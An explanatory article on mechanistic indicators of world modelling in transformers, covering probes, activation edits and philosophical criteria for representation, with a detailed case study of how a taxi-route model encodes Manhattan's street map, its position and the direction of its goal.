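# Mechanistic indicators of world modelling across models and training checkpoints

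## What is being measured, and why look inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, meaning which intermediate quantities a network computes and which of them the output depends on. One branch looks for world models, which are sets of internal representations that mirror the structure of an environment and that the network uses to predict or act. Usage varies, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term lacks a precise definition. World modelling is the wider set of capacities a network uses to represent its environment, track its situation there and choose an output based on both. A mechanistic indicator is a score for one of these capacities that researchers compute from the network's internal activity or from deliberate edits to it, whereas a behavioural test uses only the network's outputs.

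Two systems can make the same moves for different reasons, and behavioural tests can miss the difference. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards without error by looking up move sequences in a table. They find it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Another program might keep a three-by-three grid and update it after every move. Tests on ordinary games cannot distinguish the two programs, but if the board gains a row, the grid program needs only a small change, while the table becomes useless. The difference matters in practice because it is often unclear whether a successful system will also succeed in situations outside the test.

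A model can also make mistakes when its internal map is accurate. Someone with an accurate street map can turn into a dead end because she believes she is one block further north than she is, and an observer who sees only the turn might blame the map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) traces many illegal turns by a Manhattan taxi model to this kind of error. Counting wrong turns does not distinguish an inaccurate map from a mistaken position, and the two need different fixes.

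### Place, goal and plan

"Finding the way" covers several abilities. A person who walks to the kitchen in the dark, counting doors with her hand, is doing spatial state tracking, or localisation, because she updates her position with each step. A visitor in an unfamiliar town who keeps in mind that the station is to the north-east has a goal representation. A cook who puts the rice on before chopping the vegetables, because the rice takes longer, is planning, which means taking later steps into account when choosing what to do now.

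People can have one of these without another. The visitor may be able to point towards the station and have no idea which street she is on. The same can be true of networks. A traveller with a sense of direction and a list of open streets will get a long way without planning, so good routes are not enough to show that a network plans. A researcher needs to find a representation of a later move that is present before the network makes that move, and show that this representation alters the current choice.

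### Inside a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to give that token a slightly higher probability. Tokens can also stand for turns at junctions or moves in a board game, in which case the same training produces a network that predicts turns or moves without being given a map or the rules.

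Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working model, so researchers can run the same measurement on early and late checkpoints and see what changed.

The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence. The other layers, multilayer perceptrons, transform the information at a single position, for instance by combining "Golden Gate" and "bridge" into one particular bridge. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers at that position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities. An activation is the list of numbers at one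 layer and position. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

The simplest way to look inside a model is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, to show which tokens it favours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that researchers who did this at every layer saw the network refine one prediction step by step rather than produce a series of unrelated ones. The lens detects only what already favours some next token, so it may miss a representation of a distant goal.

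A probe is more flexible. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with some fact ("the taxi is at this junction", "this square is empty") and trains a small classifier to recover the label. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, *w · x + b*, where *x* is the activation and *w* and *b* are learned numbers. If the result is positive, the probe predicts that the fact holds. Geometrically, training searches for a flat surface that separates the positive cases from the negative ones. The choice of negative cases matters a lot, because a probe for "politician" whose negative examples contain no people may have learned only to detect people.

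If a probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the fact can be decoded from the activations, but the network may not use it.

### A toy example

Averages can replace the trained classifier. Suppose a network tracks whether a traveller is at place A, B or C, and its activations at some layer consist of two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). A researcher records the activations on many journeys and averages them separately for each place. The mean of these three averages is (2, 2). Subtracting it from each average gives a difference-in-means direction for each place.

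| Place | Mean activation | Difference-in-means direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (2, −1) |
| B | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| C | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

Suppose a new journey produces the activation (3.5, 1.5). This is about 0.7 from A's mean, 2.5 from C's and 3.5 from B's, so we classify it as A.

To test whether the network uses this code, the researcher edits the activation. Subtracting A's direction gives (3.5, 1.5) − (2, −1) = (1.5, 2.5), and adding B's gives (1.5, 2.5) + (−1, 2) = (0.5, 4.5). This point is about 0.7 from B's mean and much further from the other two, so it reads as B. The original activation differed from A's mean by (−0.5, +0.5), and the edited one differs from B's mean by the same amount, so the edit has changed the place but kept the other details of the journey.

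Then the researcher lets the remaining layers run. If they use the place code, the network should output a move that suits B. If it still outputs moves that suit A, the edit has not shown that the network causally uses the code at this layer, even though the code can be decoded there. The network may still use its position, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so editing one layer may not be enough to change the move.

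The example also shows what happens when a network has more features to store than dimensions. Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so a change along one affects how strongly the others appear to be present. This effect is called interference. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called superposition. It is workable because high-dimensional spaces have room for very many *nearly* perpendicular directions, and because only a few features matter at any one time.

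Interference does most harm when the correct signal is weak. At full strength, A's activation is (4, 1), and a disturbance of (−1, 0) moves it to (3, 1), which still reads as A. If the network writes A's direction at half strength, the activation is (3, 1.5), which also reads as A, but the same disturbance moves it to (2, 1.5), which is closer to C. The network then no longer represents its position correctly, even though the stored averages for A, B and C are unchanged and still distinguish the three places.

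### Changing an activation

The toy edit is an intervention, a deliberate change a researcher makes to activations to test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature.

Steering adds or amplifies a direction. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When the feature was fixed at ten times its normal maximum and the model was asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This is clear evidence that the feature can influence the model's output, but weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily uses it, because the activation never gets that high in normal operation. Edits that stay within the normal range and are compared with random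 edits of the same size are more informative.

Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what stops working. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another to see whether the output changes to match the copied activation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that used a method similar to patching. They took a vector from a run in which a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in runs about other countries. With the vector added, "China" led to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the vector captures only part of how the model finds capitals.

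### When a readable pattern counts as a world model

Philosophers of mind who debate internal maps usually start from structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Place cells in the rat hippocampus are the textbook example. Each fires mostly when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together.

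A correspondence between a system's internal states and the world doesn't by itself show that the states represent the world, because with enough states and enough freedom in pairing them up, we can find a correspondence with almost anything. Shea (2014) concludes in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that an isomorphism (an exact structural match) must be used, and therefore usable, before it can help determine what a state represents. Williams borrows an example from Shea's work. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could surely match their colours to some pattern in the surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

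Williams divides "use" into two requirements. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well that structure matches the external one. A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might affect its behaviour and also happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

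Li and colleagues turn similar ideas into conditions that an experimenter can check. They illustrate the definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a living room, a camera α turns it into input, and a network converts the input into motor commands. Cut the network at some layer. Call the part before the cut *f₁*, the part after it *f₂* and the activations at the cut *Z*. Let φ be a simple description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan *M*, and let *g* be a simple reader, such as a linear probe, that goes from *Z* to *M*. The activations contain a world model if, for every state *w* of the room,

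*g*(*f₁*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

In words, reading the activations gives the same answer as inspecting the room and marking the floor plan, though in practice the match is approximate. The restriction to simple functions matters because without it one could define *g* as anything and call the result a model.

Three further conditions guard against empty successes:

- The model is *learned* if an equally simple reader could not get the same answer straight from the input. This is easier to violate than it looks. For many dynamical systems with *n* dimensions, a window of 2*n* + 1 successive readings from a single instrument already contains an image of the full state, so finding that image inside a network may show nothing about the network.
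- It is *emergent* if a simple reader could not get it from the output. When the task is to report the sentiment of a review, an internal representation of sentiment is no surprise. (Elsewhere "emergent" often means "appearing suddenly in training". Li and colleagues explicitly set that sense aside.)
- It is *causal* if its value determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked sentiment. Fixing the neuron at zero produced negative text and fixing it at one produced positive text.

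Because of the "learned" condition, a probe's accuracy means little on its own. It must be compared with a baseline, which is the score obtainable from the raw input or from a random, untrained transformation of it. An accuracy of 95 per cent is weak evidence of learning if the baseline is 93.

This definition is deliberately weak in that it covers the current state of the world but not how actions would change it. A network could satisfy it without being able to look ahead.

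Language models raise a harder problem because they receive only text. Suppose that activations for colour words mirror the similarities between colours. The network may be representing the colours themselves, or it may be using patterns in how people write about them, which mirror the same similarities. Williams proposes testing the two explanations where their predictions differ. For example, "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. A researcher could adjust the model's internal geometry towards the true capitals or towards the common pairings and see which change helps the model more at its own task. Williams also discusses an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed activations away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming its country. They did not run the matching test on word statistics.

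Researchers disagree about how that comparison would come out. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that features in models trained only on next-token prediction represent co-occurrence statistics, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that next-token training alone may, in limited domains, select for internal states that are about the world. This dispute matters less for a mechanistic indicator than one might expect, because both sides can accept that a variable is readable, that editing it changes the output in the predicted way, and that a score can record how reliably this happens. They disagree about what the variable represents. In a closed artificial world, that disagreement may be untestable, because the statistics of legal sequences hardly differ from the rules that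 generate them.

### From mechanisms to understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière stress in a post about their paper that having states that represent something does not entail having a mind or understanding language. Beckmann and Queloz want to go further, so they divide understanding into tiers, assuming that to understand is to grasp connections.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is the main example. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts, which may be fixed ("Marie Curie was a physicist") or may change, like the position on a game board. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

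Their case for the last tier also shows what internal measurement adds to the study of training. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon answered every training example correctly but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers found a circuit in the network that represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. At various points in training, they ablated the circuit and, separately, everything except the circuit. The ablations showed that the circuit had formed before the jump in accuracy, so test accuracy alone would have dated it too late. The jump came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

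Beckmann and Queloz take seriously an objection about the second tier. A climate model contains no variable for the jet stream, yet a classifier given the right background knowledge could recover the jet stream from the simulated winds. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. By the same reasoning, the objection goes, being able to recover a game position from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network understands the game.

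Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe can recover the board state from its activations, so the model represents the board in a simple format. The directions for neighbouring squares are also close to one another, which mirrors the layout of the board. When researchers edit the represented position, the model tends to choose moves that are legal on the edited board.

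These replies are not equally strong. Beckmann and Queloz concede that nobody has yet shown how the network exploits the grid-like layout, so by Shea's standard that correspondence still counts as unused. The editing result is stronger evidence, but it does not answer the objection by itself, because changing the simulated winds would also change the climate model's forecast. Othello-GPT differs from the climate model in combining a simple format with causal use. It has a compact variable for each square, which researchers can change and later layers use. The climate model, as the sceptic describes it, has no such variable for the jet stream. This combination is a good reason to say that Othello-GPT represents the board. Saying that it also understands the board requires accepting that understanding consists in grasping connections, and a sceptic about machine understanding could reject that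 premise without disputing any of the measurements.

Beckmann and Queloz caution that networks tend to run several mechanisms in parallel, some general and some crude, and that the crude ones can determine the output. They cite work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handled logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to whether the premises sounded plausible could override it. A model may therefore contain the right mechanism and score well on an indicator for it, yet use a different mechanism to produce its answer.

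## How map, position and goal direction are measured in a Manhattan taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues define separate indicators for the map, the current position and the direction of the goal, and compute all three in one transformer that predicts the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan. The model comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), where Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained it to test whether a network that receives only directions would recover the street map. The street map is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Half the intersections have at most two exits.

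Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination, the direction taken at every intersection and a final stop token. In this version of the data, the rides are random walks. Vafa and colleagues picked a starting intersection and a length between 3 and 100 at random, then took a random exit at every step. The destination is wherever the walk ended, so the directions were not chosen to reach it.

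The network has the architecture of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each activation and about 1.5 billion weights. It was trained on about 91 million walks, once each. The next turn it rates most likely is almost always legal, and a linear probe on its last layer recovers the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But Vafa and colleagues tested its routes and concluded that its map was incoherent.

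### Reading the taxi's position

The position indicator applies the averaging method from the toy example to thousands of places. For each intersection *v*, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations from moments when a taxi stood there. Calling this average *c_v*, and the mean over all intersections *c̄*, the difference-in-means direction is

*u_v* = *c_v* − *c̄*.

Layer 18 gave the best results. There, the intersection whose average activation was nearest to the taxi's activation was the correct one in 99.7 per cent of about 200,000 states from held-out rides. A trained linear probe reached 98.1 per cent.

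Overall accuracy can hide a few intersections that the method always gets wrong. The indicator is therefore the share of intersections that the method identifies correctly in at least 90 per cent of their held-out states. In a separate evaluation on 6,000 rides, this share was 99.6 per cent of the 4,497 intersections that the taxis visited. The lowest accuracy for any intersection was 77.8 per cent.

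Guessing would identify the correct intersection about once in several thousand attempts. Vafa and colleagues found a higher baseline, 10 per cent, by probing an untrained transformer. They used a different method and layer, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that training produced the position code.

A high score requires the network to have distinct directions for different intersections and to represent the correct one during the ride. A low score could therefore mean that the directions are not distinct enough, or that they are distinct but the network tracks its position poorly.

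### Moving the taxi by editing an activation

To find out whether the network uses these directions, the researchers "teleport" the taxi. Suppose a goal D lies one block north of intersection X and one block east of intersection T. The prompt takes the taxi from its origin to X in a single move, so the correct next move is north. At the token for that first move, in layer 11, the researchers change the activation *h* to

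*h* + 1.5*u_T* − 1.5*u_X*.

They run the remaining layers and take the highest-scoring token among the eight moves and the stop token. The edit has worked if the result is east, because east leads from T to D. To produce east, the network has to combine the false position with the true goal. An edit that only favoured some legal exit from T would often fail.

On 200 such scenes, the edited model chose the right move 93.0 per cent of the time. The unedited model never chose it, and the model edited with the directions of random intersections chose it in 8.0 per cent of scenes. The researchers had selected the edit strength of 1.5 on these same scenes, which slightly inflates the result. They then tested the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes, which covered 4,202 intersections. The causal indicator is the share of intersections for which the edit succeeds in more than half of their scenes,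 and it was 94.0 per cent. The edit succeeded in every scene for about two thirds of the intersections.

A strength of 1.5 exaggerates the natural difference between two intersections. A plain swap at strength 1, like the one in the toy example, still worked in 76.5 per cent of the 200 scenes, so the effect does not depend on pushing the network far outside its normal range. But the test covers only scenes in which the taxi has made one move and both its true and false positions are next to the goal.

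Edits along the trained probe's directions worked less well, succeeding in at most 59.0 per cent of scenes, even though those directions read the position almost as well as the averages did. A classifier can use any difference that separates the cases, including differences that later layers ignore, so reading accuracy is a poor guide to which direction the network uses. The best layer for editing also comes before the best layer for reading, probably because the network has begun to turn the position into a move by layer 18.

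### How the position stays up to date

Because attention gives a network access to every earlier token, the network could find the taxi's position by adding up all the moves since the origin again at every step. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that do something close to this after training on random walks over a square grid. Their first attention layer averages the past moves with nearly equal weights, and the average move and the number of steps together determine the position. This works because the order of moves doesn't affect the final position on a regular grid. In Manhattan, streets meet at odd angles and many run one way, so the same moves in another order may lead somewhere else or be impossible.

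The taxi model mostly computes the taxi's current position by updating the previous one. Beckmann and colleagues showed this by erasing past positions. They replaced the part of the activation that encodes position at each earlier move with the average for that type of move. The activation then still encoded that the taxi went north, for example, but not from which intersection. They then recomputed only the latest token and tried to read the current position.

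On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the part of the activations that records where the taxi has been cut accuracy from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing a random part of the same size left accuracy at 99.8 per cent, and subtracting the activation directions for past moves left it at 99.0 per cent. The network therefore depends far more on its record of where the taxi has been than on its record of which way the taxi turned.

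The record is partly redundant. Accuracy was 60.0 per cent when the researchers spared only the most recent past position, 91.7 per cent when they spared the last six, and 99.2 per cent when they spared the last twenty. Beckmann and colleagues call these recent positions the look-back window. The window matters less at the beginning of a ride. After two to four moves, the network still reached 69.2 per cent accuracy without any past positions, presumably because it could work forward from the origin.

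### Which exits exist and where they lead

To have a map, the network must encode the streets that connect places as well as the places themselves. The simplest part of this is which exits each intersection has. The researchers applied the logit lens to the average activation for each intersection at layer 31 and counted every move with a probability above 1 per cent as legal. This recovered the complete set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections. Always guessing the most common set would be right 9.6 per cent of the time.

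At layer 31, however, the average activation is already close to the prediction that the network is about to make, so this indicator measures something near to behaviour. Earlier layers provide better evidence about the map itself. At layer 18, a linear probe fitted on 80 per cent of the intersections predicted legal moves at the others with an F1 score of 0.989. (F1 combines the share of legal moves found with the share of "legal" verdicts that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

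Two tests check whether the model represents which intersection a move leads to, beyond whether a move in that direction is possible. In the *steering test*, the researchers build an artificial ride with an origin, a destination, one past position and one move. They replace the activations at the origin, destination and past position with averages over many rides to remove information about any particular route. Then they add the direction for an intersection A at the past-position token, feed in a move such as "east", and measure which of the 4,516 intersection directions grows most at the "east" token. The direction for the intersection east of A should grow most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

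The *probing test* uses activations from ordinary rides. For each of the eight moves, a linear probe predicts the direction of the intersection that the move would reach, whether or not the taxi made that move. The researchers fitted the probes on three quarters of the starting intersections and tested them on the rest. At layer 15, the intersection closest to the prediction was the correct one in 89.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.03 per cent for probes fitted to shuffled answers.

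An advantage of the steering test is that the network itself computes the step from A to the next intersection. Its weakness is the artificial prompt, which supplies only one past position when the network normally has many. The probing test avoids that problem, but the probe itself may account for some of its success. If the intersection directions also encode geography, a linear function might learn to shift any position one block east without the network having computed where that street goes. Beckmann and colleagues treat a high steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a model encodes the streets. They prefer the probing test as an indicator because its score changes more sensibly across checkpoints.

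The directions encode geography. A linear function fitted on 80 per cent of them at layer 6 predicted the latitude and longitude of the remaining intersections with an R² of 0.988, and so explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in each coordinate. An untrained network with the same architecture reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. These scores are probably so high because taxis passing through neighbouring intersections tend to have similar origins and destinations, and averaging preserves this overlap. Beckmann and colleagues base their evidence that the network uses a map on teleportation and the steering test, and do not claim that the taxi model uses the coordinates.

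### Thousands of places in a small space

The network stores 4,516 intersection directions in activations with 1,600 dimensions, so it has to use superposition. The two indicators for superposition are the number of dimensions that hold 90 per cent of the directions' variance (only 244 of the 1,600) and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour (48.1 degrees).

The directions that represent intersections in the taxi model overlap more than random directions would. The absolute cosine similarity between two intersections, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, averages 0.073, compared with 0.020 for random directions in 1,600 dimensions. The network had enough dimensions to keep the intersections less similar, so something in training must make some of them more similar.

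The direction that represents each intersection in the model mostly reflects which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their exits and averaged the directions in each group. For 91.4 per cent of intersections, the closest group average was their own group's. The researchers call this arrangement affordance packing, after the psychologists' word for the actions that a place or an object makes possible.

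The 91.4 per cent is somewhat inflated because each group's average includes the intersection under test, so an intersection with a unique set of exits would pass automatically. A stricter measure compares each intersection with its nearest neighbour, which had the same exits in 61.0 per cent of cases. The most common set of exits belongs to 9.6 per cent of intersections, so random pairs would match less than a tenth of the time. The packing therefore still appears on the stricter measure.

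Geography influences the directions less than legal moves do. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the directions into 104 clusters, then measured how well they matched other groupings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.574 against the legal-move groups and 0.192 against clusters of nearby places. Among intersections with the same exits, nearby pairs had slightly more similar directions than distant pairs.

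Next-move prediction encourages a network to arrange places in this way, because intersections with the same exits call for similar outputs. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues found a related pattern in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), using a smaller GPT-2 model that they trained on random walks through four-by-four grids. In its last two layers, corner positions formed four clusters, edge positions grouped by the moves they allowed, and central positions merged into one cluster. Grouping so close to the output is unsurprising, since those layers have to produce the next-move prediction. In the taxi model, the grouping is already strong at layer 18 of 48, where the researchers can also identify nearly every individual intersection.

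Under affordance packing, the network can represent the taxi at the wrong intersection and still make a legal move. If interference makes the wrong intersection most active, its direction is most likely close to that of the correct one, and it probably has the same exits. Counting illegal moves will therefore miss many position errors.

### The goal compass

To choose among the legal exits, the model has a second representation, the goal compass, which encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination.

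To find the goal direction in the model's activations, Beckmann and colleagues had to separate it from the taxi's position. A taxi at the northern tip of Manhattan has nearly all its possible goals to the south, so averaging the activations of taxis with southern goals would produce a result that partly describes northern intersections. The researchers reduced this problem by first subtracting the average activation at the taxi's current intersection from each activation.

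They then sorted the activations by the bearing of the goal into 16 bins, each 22.5 degrees wide, and averaged within each bin. Let *μ_b* be the average for bin *b*, after subtraction of the mean over all bins, and let *θ_b* be the bearing at its centre. Two sums give the axes of the compass:

*v*_cos = Σ cos(*θ_b*) *μ_b*

*v*_sin = Σ sin(*θ_b*) *μ_b*

where *b* runs from 1 to 16. With only four bins, and bearings counted clockwise from north, *v*_cos would be the northern average minus the southern one, and *v*_sin would be the eastern average minus the western one. The other twelve bins contribute to both axes in proportion to how far they point along each.

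To read the compass on a new ride, the researchers scale both axes to length one and measure how far the activation extends along them. The bearing is the angle

atan2(*h* · *v*_sin, *h* · *v*_cos),

where *h* is now the activation minus a fixed mean. An activation that extends equally far along the northern and eastern axes, for example, gives a bearing of 45 degrees, or north-east. On 3,000 held-out rides, the median error at layer 16 was 18.1 degrees, leaving out moments when the taxi was within two moves of its goal. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees.

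The steering indicator tests whether the taxi follows the compass. At every move, the researchers replaced the compass reading at layer 15 with a bearing of their choice. The model made up to 12 moves, taking its highest-scoring legal move each time, and the researchers compared the bearing from start to finish with the imposed bearing. Across 16 bearings, the median error was 18.1 degrees. This matches the reading error only by coincidence, as the two figures measure different things at different layers. The street layout accounts for little of the steering error, because the best endpoint reachable in exactly 12 moves was typically only 1.0 degree off.

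The researchers imposed a strong signal by adding a vector as long as the whole remaining activation, but weaker edits worked too. When the added vector was a quarter as long, the cosine between the imposed direction and the direction of travel still averaged 0.83, compared with 0.92 at full strength.

Deleting the compass is a better test of what it contributes to ordinary rides. The researchers deleted the two-dimensional compass plane at layer 18, let the model generate rides of up to 128 moves, and counted a ride as successful if it passed through the goal. As a control, they deleted a random plane instead.

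| Distance to goal at start | Number of tasks | Reached goal, compass intact | Reached goal, compass removed | Reached goal, random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 31 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 moves | 50 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 moves | 115 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 moves | 466 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, at least 99.5 per cent of moves remained legal at every distance, but the taxi usually missed a distant goal. Some of the remaining successes may be luck, since a taxi that takes 128 random turns has a fair chance of passing a place three blocks away. Later layers might also recover some information about the goal from the destination token, which the edit left in place.

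The map and compass therefore have different functions, as the output scores also show. When the logit lens is applied to the intersection directions at layer 32, legal moves get a logit of about +12 and illegal moves about −4. Among the legal moves, the logits for those towards the goal and those away from it differ by only 0.11. Turning the compass from away to towards the goal changes that difference by 1.94. The comparison is uneven because the first number comes from reading an activation and the second from a strong edit, but it agrees with the ablation.

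### When to stop and how directly to travel

Two further features concern the end of a ride. To find the *at-goal* feature, the researchers compared two versions of the same ride, one with the current intersection as the destination and one with a destination at least 15 moves away. A difference-in-means direction at layer 20 separated the two versions perfectly on held-out pairs. Adding this direction in the middle of a ride made "stop" the highest-scoring token in 98.3 per cent of cases, while adding a random direction of the same length never did.

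A random walk may pass through its final destination and return later, so the model gives the stop token an average probability of only 0.55 when the taxi is at its goal. The *commit-to-goal* feature controls whether the model ends the ride there. Beckmann and colleagues compared moments when a training walk ended at its destination with moments when a walk passed through and continued. The resulting direction at layer 16 separated the two in 83.6 per cent of held-out cases.

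The same direction also affects the route before arrival. Without intervention, the model's successful rides between places 10 to 25 moves apart were 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. When the researchers pushed the direction towards commitment, the ratio fell to 1.26, and the share of rides that ended at the goal dropped from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent. The model can therefore take nearly direct routes, even though the walks it learned from rarely took them.

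### Does a goal compass amount to planning?

Planning, as defined earlier, requires a representation of some later step that affects the present choice. A compass represents only the direction of the endpoint, so a taxi that holds a bearing and takes nearly direct routes may look as if it is planning when it is not.

A model can also acquire a sense of direction from prediction alone. The mathematics is simplest in the square-grid setting of *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, where a walker moves right, left, up or down at random, but we know where it will be after a fixed number of steps. The probability of each next move is proportional to the number of ways to complete the walk after that move.

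The answer becomes compact in diagonal coordinates, *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*. Every move changes each of them by +1 or −1. A move to the right, for instance, raises both, while a move up raises *u* and lowers *v*. If the endpoint is at (*p_u*, *p_v*) and *τ* steps remain, the probability of a move with changes Δ*u* and Δ*v* is

¼ × (1 + Δ*u* (*p_u* − *u*)/*τ*) × (1 + Δ*v* (*p_v* − *v*)/*τ*).

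Suppose the endpoint is four blocks to the right and eight steps remain. Both fractions are then 4/8, and the probabilities are 56 per cent for right, 6 per cent for left and 19 per cent each for up and down. With 20 steps remaining, the walker favours right less strongly, at 36 per cent against 16 per cent for left. With four steps remaining, the walker has to go right every time.

The best prediction therefore gives a higher probability to steps towards the endpoint, even though the walker is not trying to reach it, and this bias grows as fewer steps remain. Calculating the prediction requires only the displacement to the endpoint and the number of steps remaining, not a route.

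The taxi model's training data have the same structure, since the prompt names the place where a random walk ended. A network that predicts these walks well should favour exits that make the known ending more likely, and it can approximate this with little computation by using the bearing to that place. The analogy is imperfect because the taxi prompt does not give the length of the walk and Manhattan is not a regular grid. Still, Beckmann and colleagues found that commitment to the goal rises late in long rides, as expected of a network trained on walks that all ended within about 100 moves.

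The nearly direct routes are also weak evidence for planning. On a regular street grid, many routes between two places are equally short, and a taxi that keeps choosing legal moves towards its goal will usually follow one of them.

A better test would use places where the bearing to the goal is misleading. If the street towards the goal is a dead end, or one-way in the wrong direction, a driver who plans will first go away from the goal. The compass experiments do not isolate such cases, and success in these cases would not settle whether the model plans. The grid-walker study included a grid with obstacles around a fixed endpoint, where the simple formula no longer holds, and transformers with one or two layers still reached the best possible prediction loss. Networks that small may have learned which moves are likely at each position and time, without working out a way round. This would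 be harder for the taxi model, which has thousands of possible destinations, but not obviously impossible for the most frequent detours.

The street-probing test comes closest to measuring lookahead, because it uses the current activation to predict where each available exit would lead, including exits the taxi does not take. This would count as planning only if the model used those possible next positions to choose its move. One could test this by editing the model's representation of where one exit leads, leaving the current position and the compass unchanged, and checking whether the model becomes less likely to take that exit.

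## What tests of the taxi model's routes show and what they miss

Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi model by the routes it produced and concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map of New York. Beckmann and colleagues later examined the same network's activations and found an accurate map. Both groups agree that the model makes mistakes, but they disagree about whether those mistakes are evidence that it lacks an accurate map.

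### Same place, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a set of states with fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where each move leads. In a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. Two rides at the same intersection with the same destination must therefore allow exactly the same continuations, whatever routes they took to get there. Conversely, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states of an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is legal from only one of them.

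This leads to a definition of success that refers only to outputs. Let *L^W*(*q*) be the set of continuations that are legal from state *q*, and *L^m*(*s*) the set that the model accepts after a history *s*. The model has recovered the world *W* if

*L^m*(*s*) = *L^W*(*q*)

for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to it. In theory, the model accepts a continuation if it gives it any positive probability. Real networks give some probability to everything, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if every token in it has a probability above a threshold *ε*, which they usually set at 1 per cent.

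A model satisfies this definition if it always predicts correctly which next moves are legal, but it may fall far short if its predictions are only nearly always correct. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. We may have to compare continuations hundreds of moves long to find out whether a model tracks the board.

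They propose two tests:

- *Compression* uses two different routes of equal length to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations after the first route and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. A single token below the threshold fails the pair, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
- *Distinction* uses two different states. The researchers collect the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after a route to the first state and rejects after a route to the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really do distinguish the states.

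The model trained on random walks scored 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall, but only 0.50 for compression. It could tell different states apart, but it treated two routes to the same state differently in half of the cases. Its compression score was 1.00 when only the next move was compared, so a test of single moves would have missed the problem.

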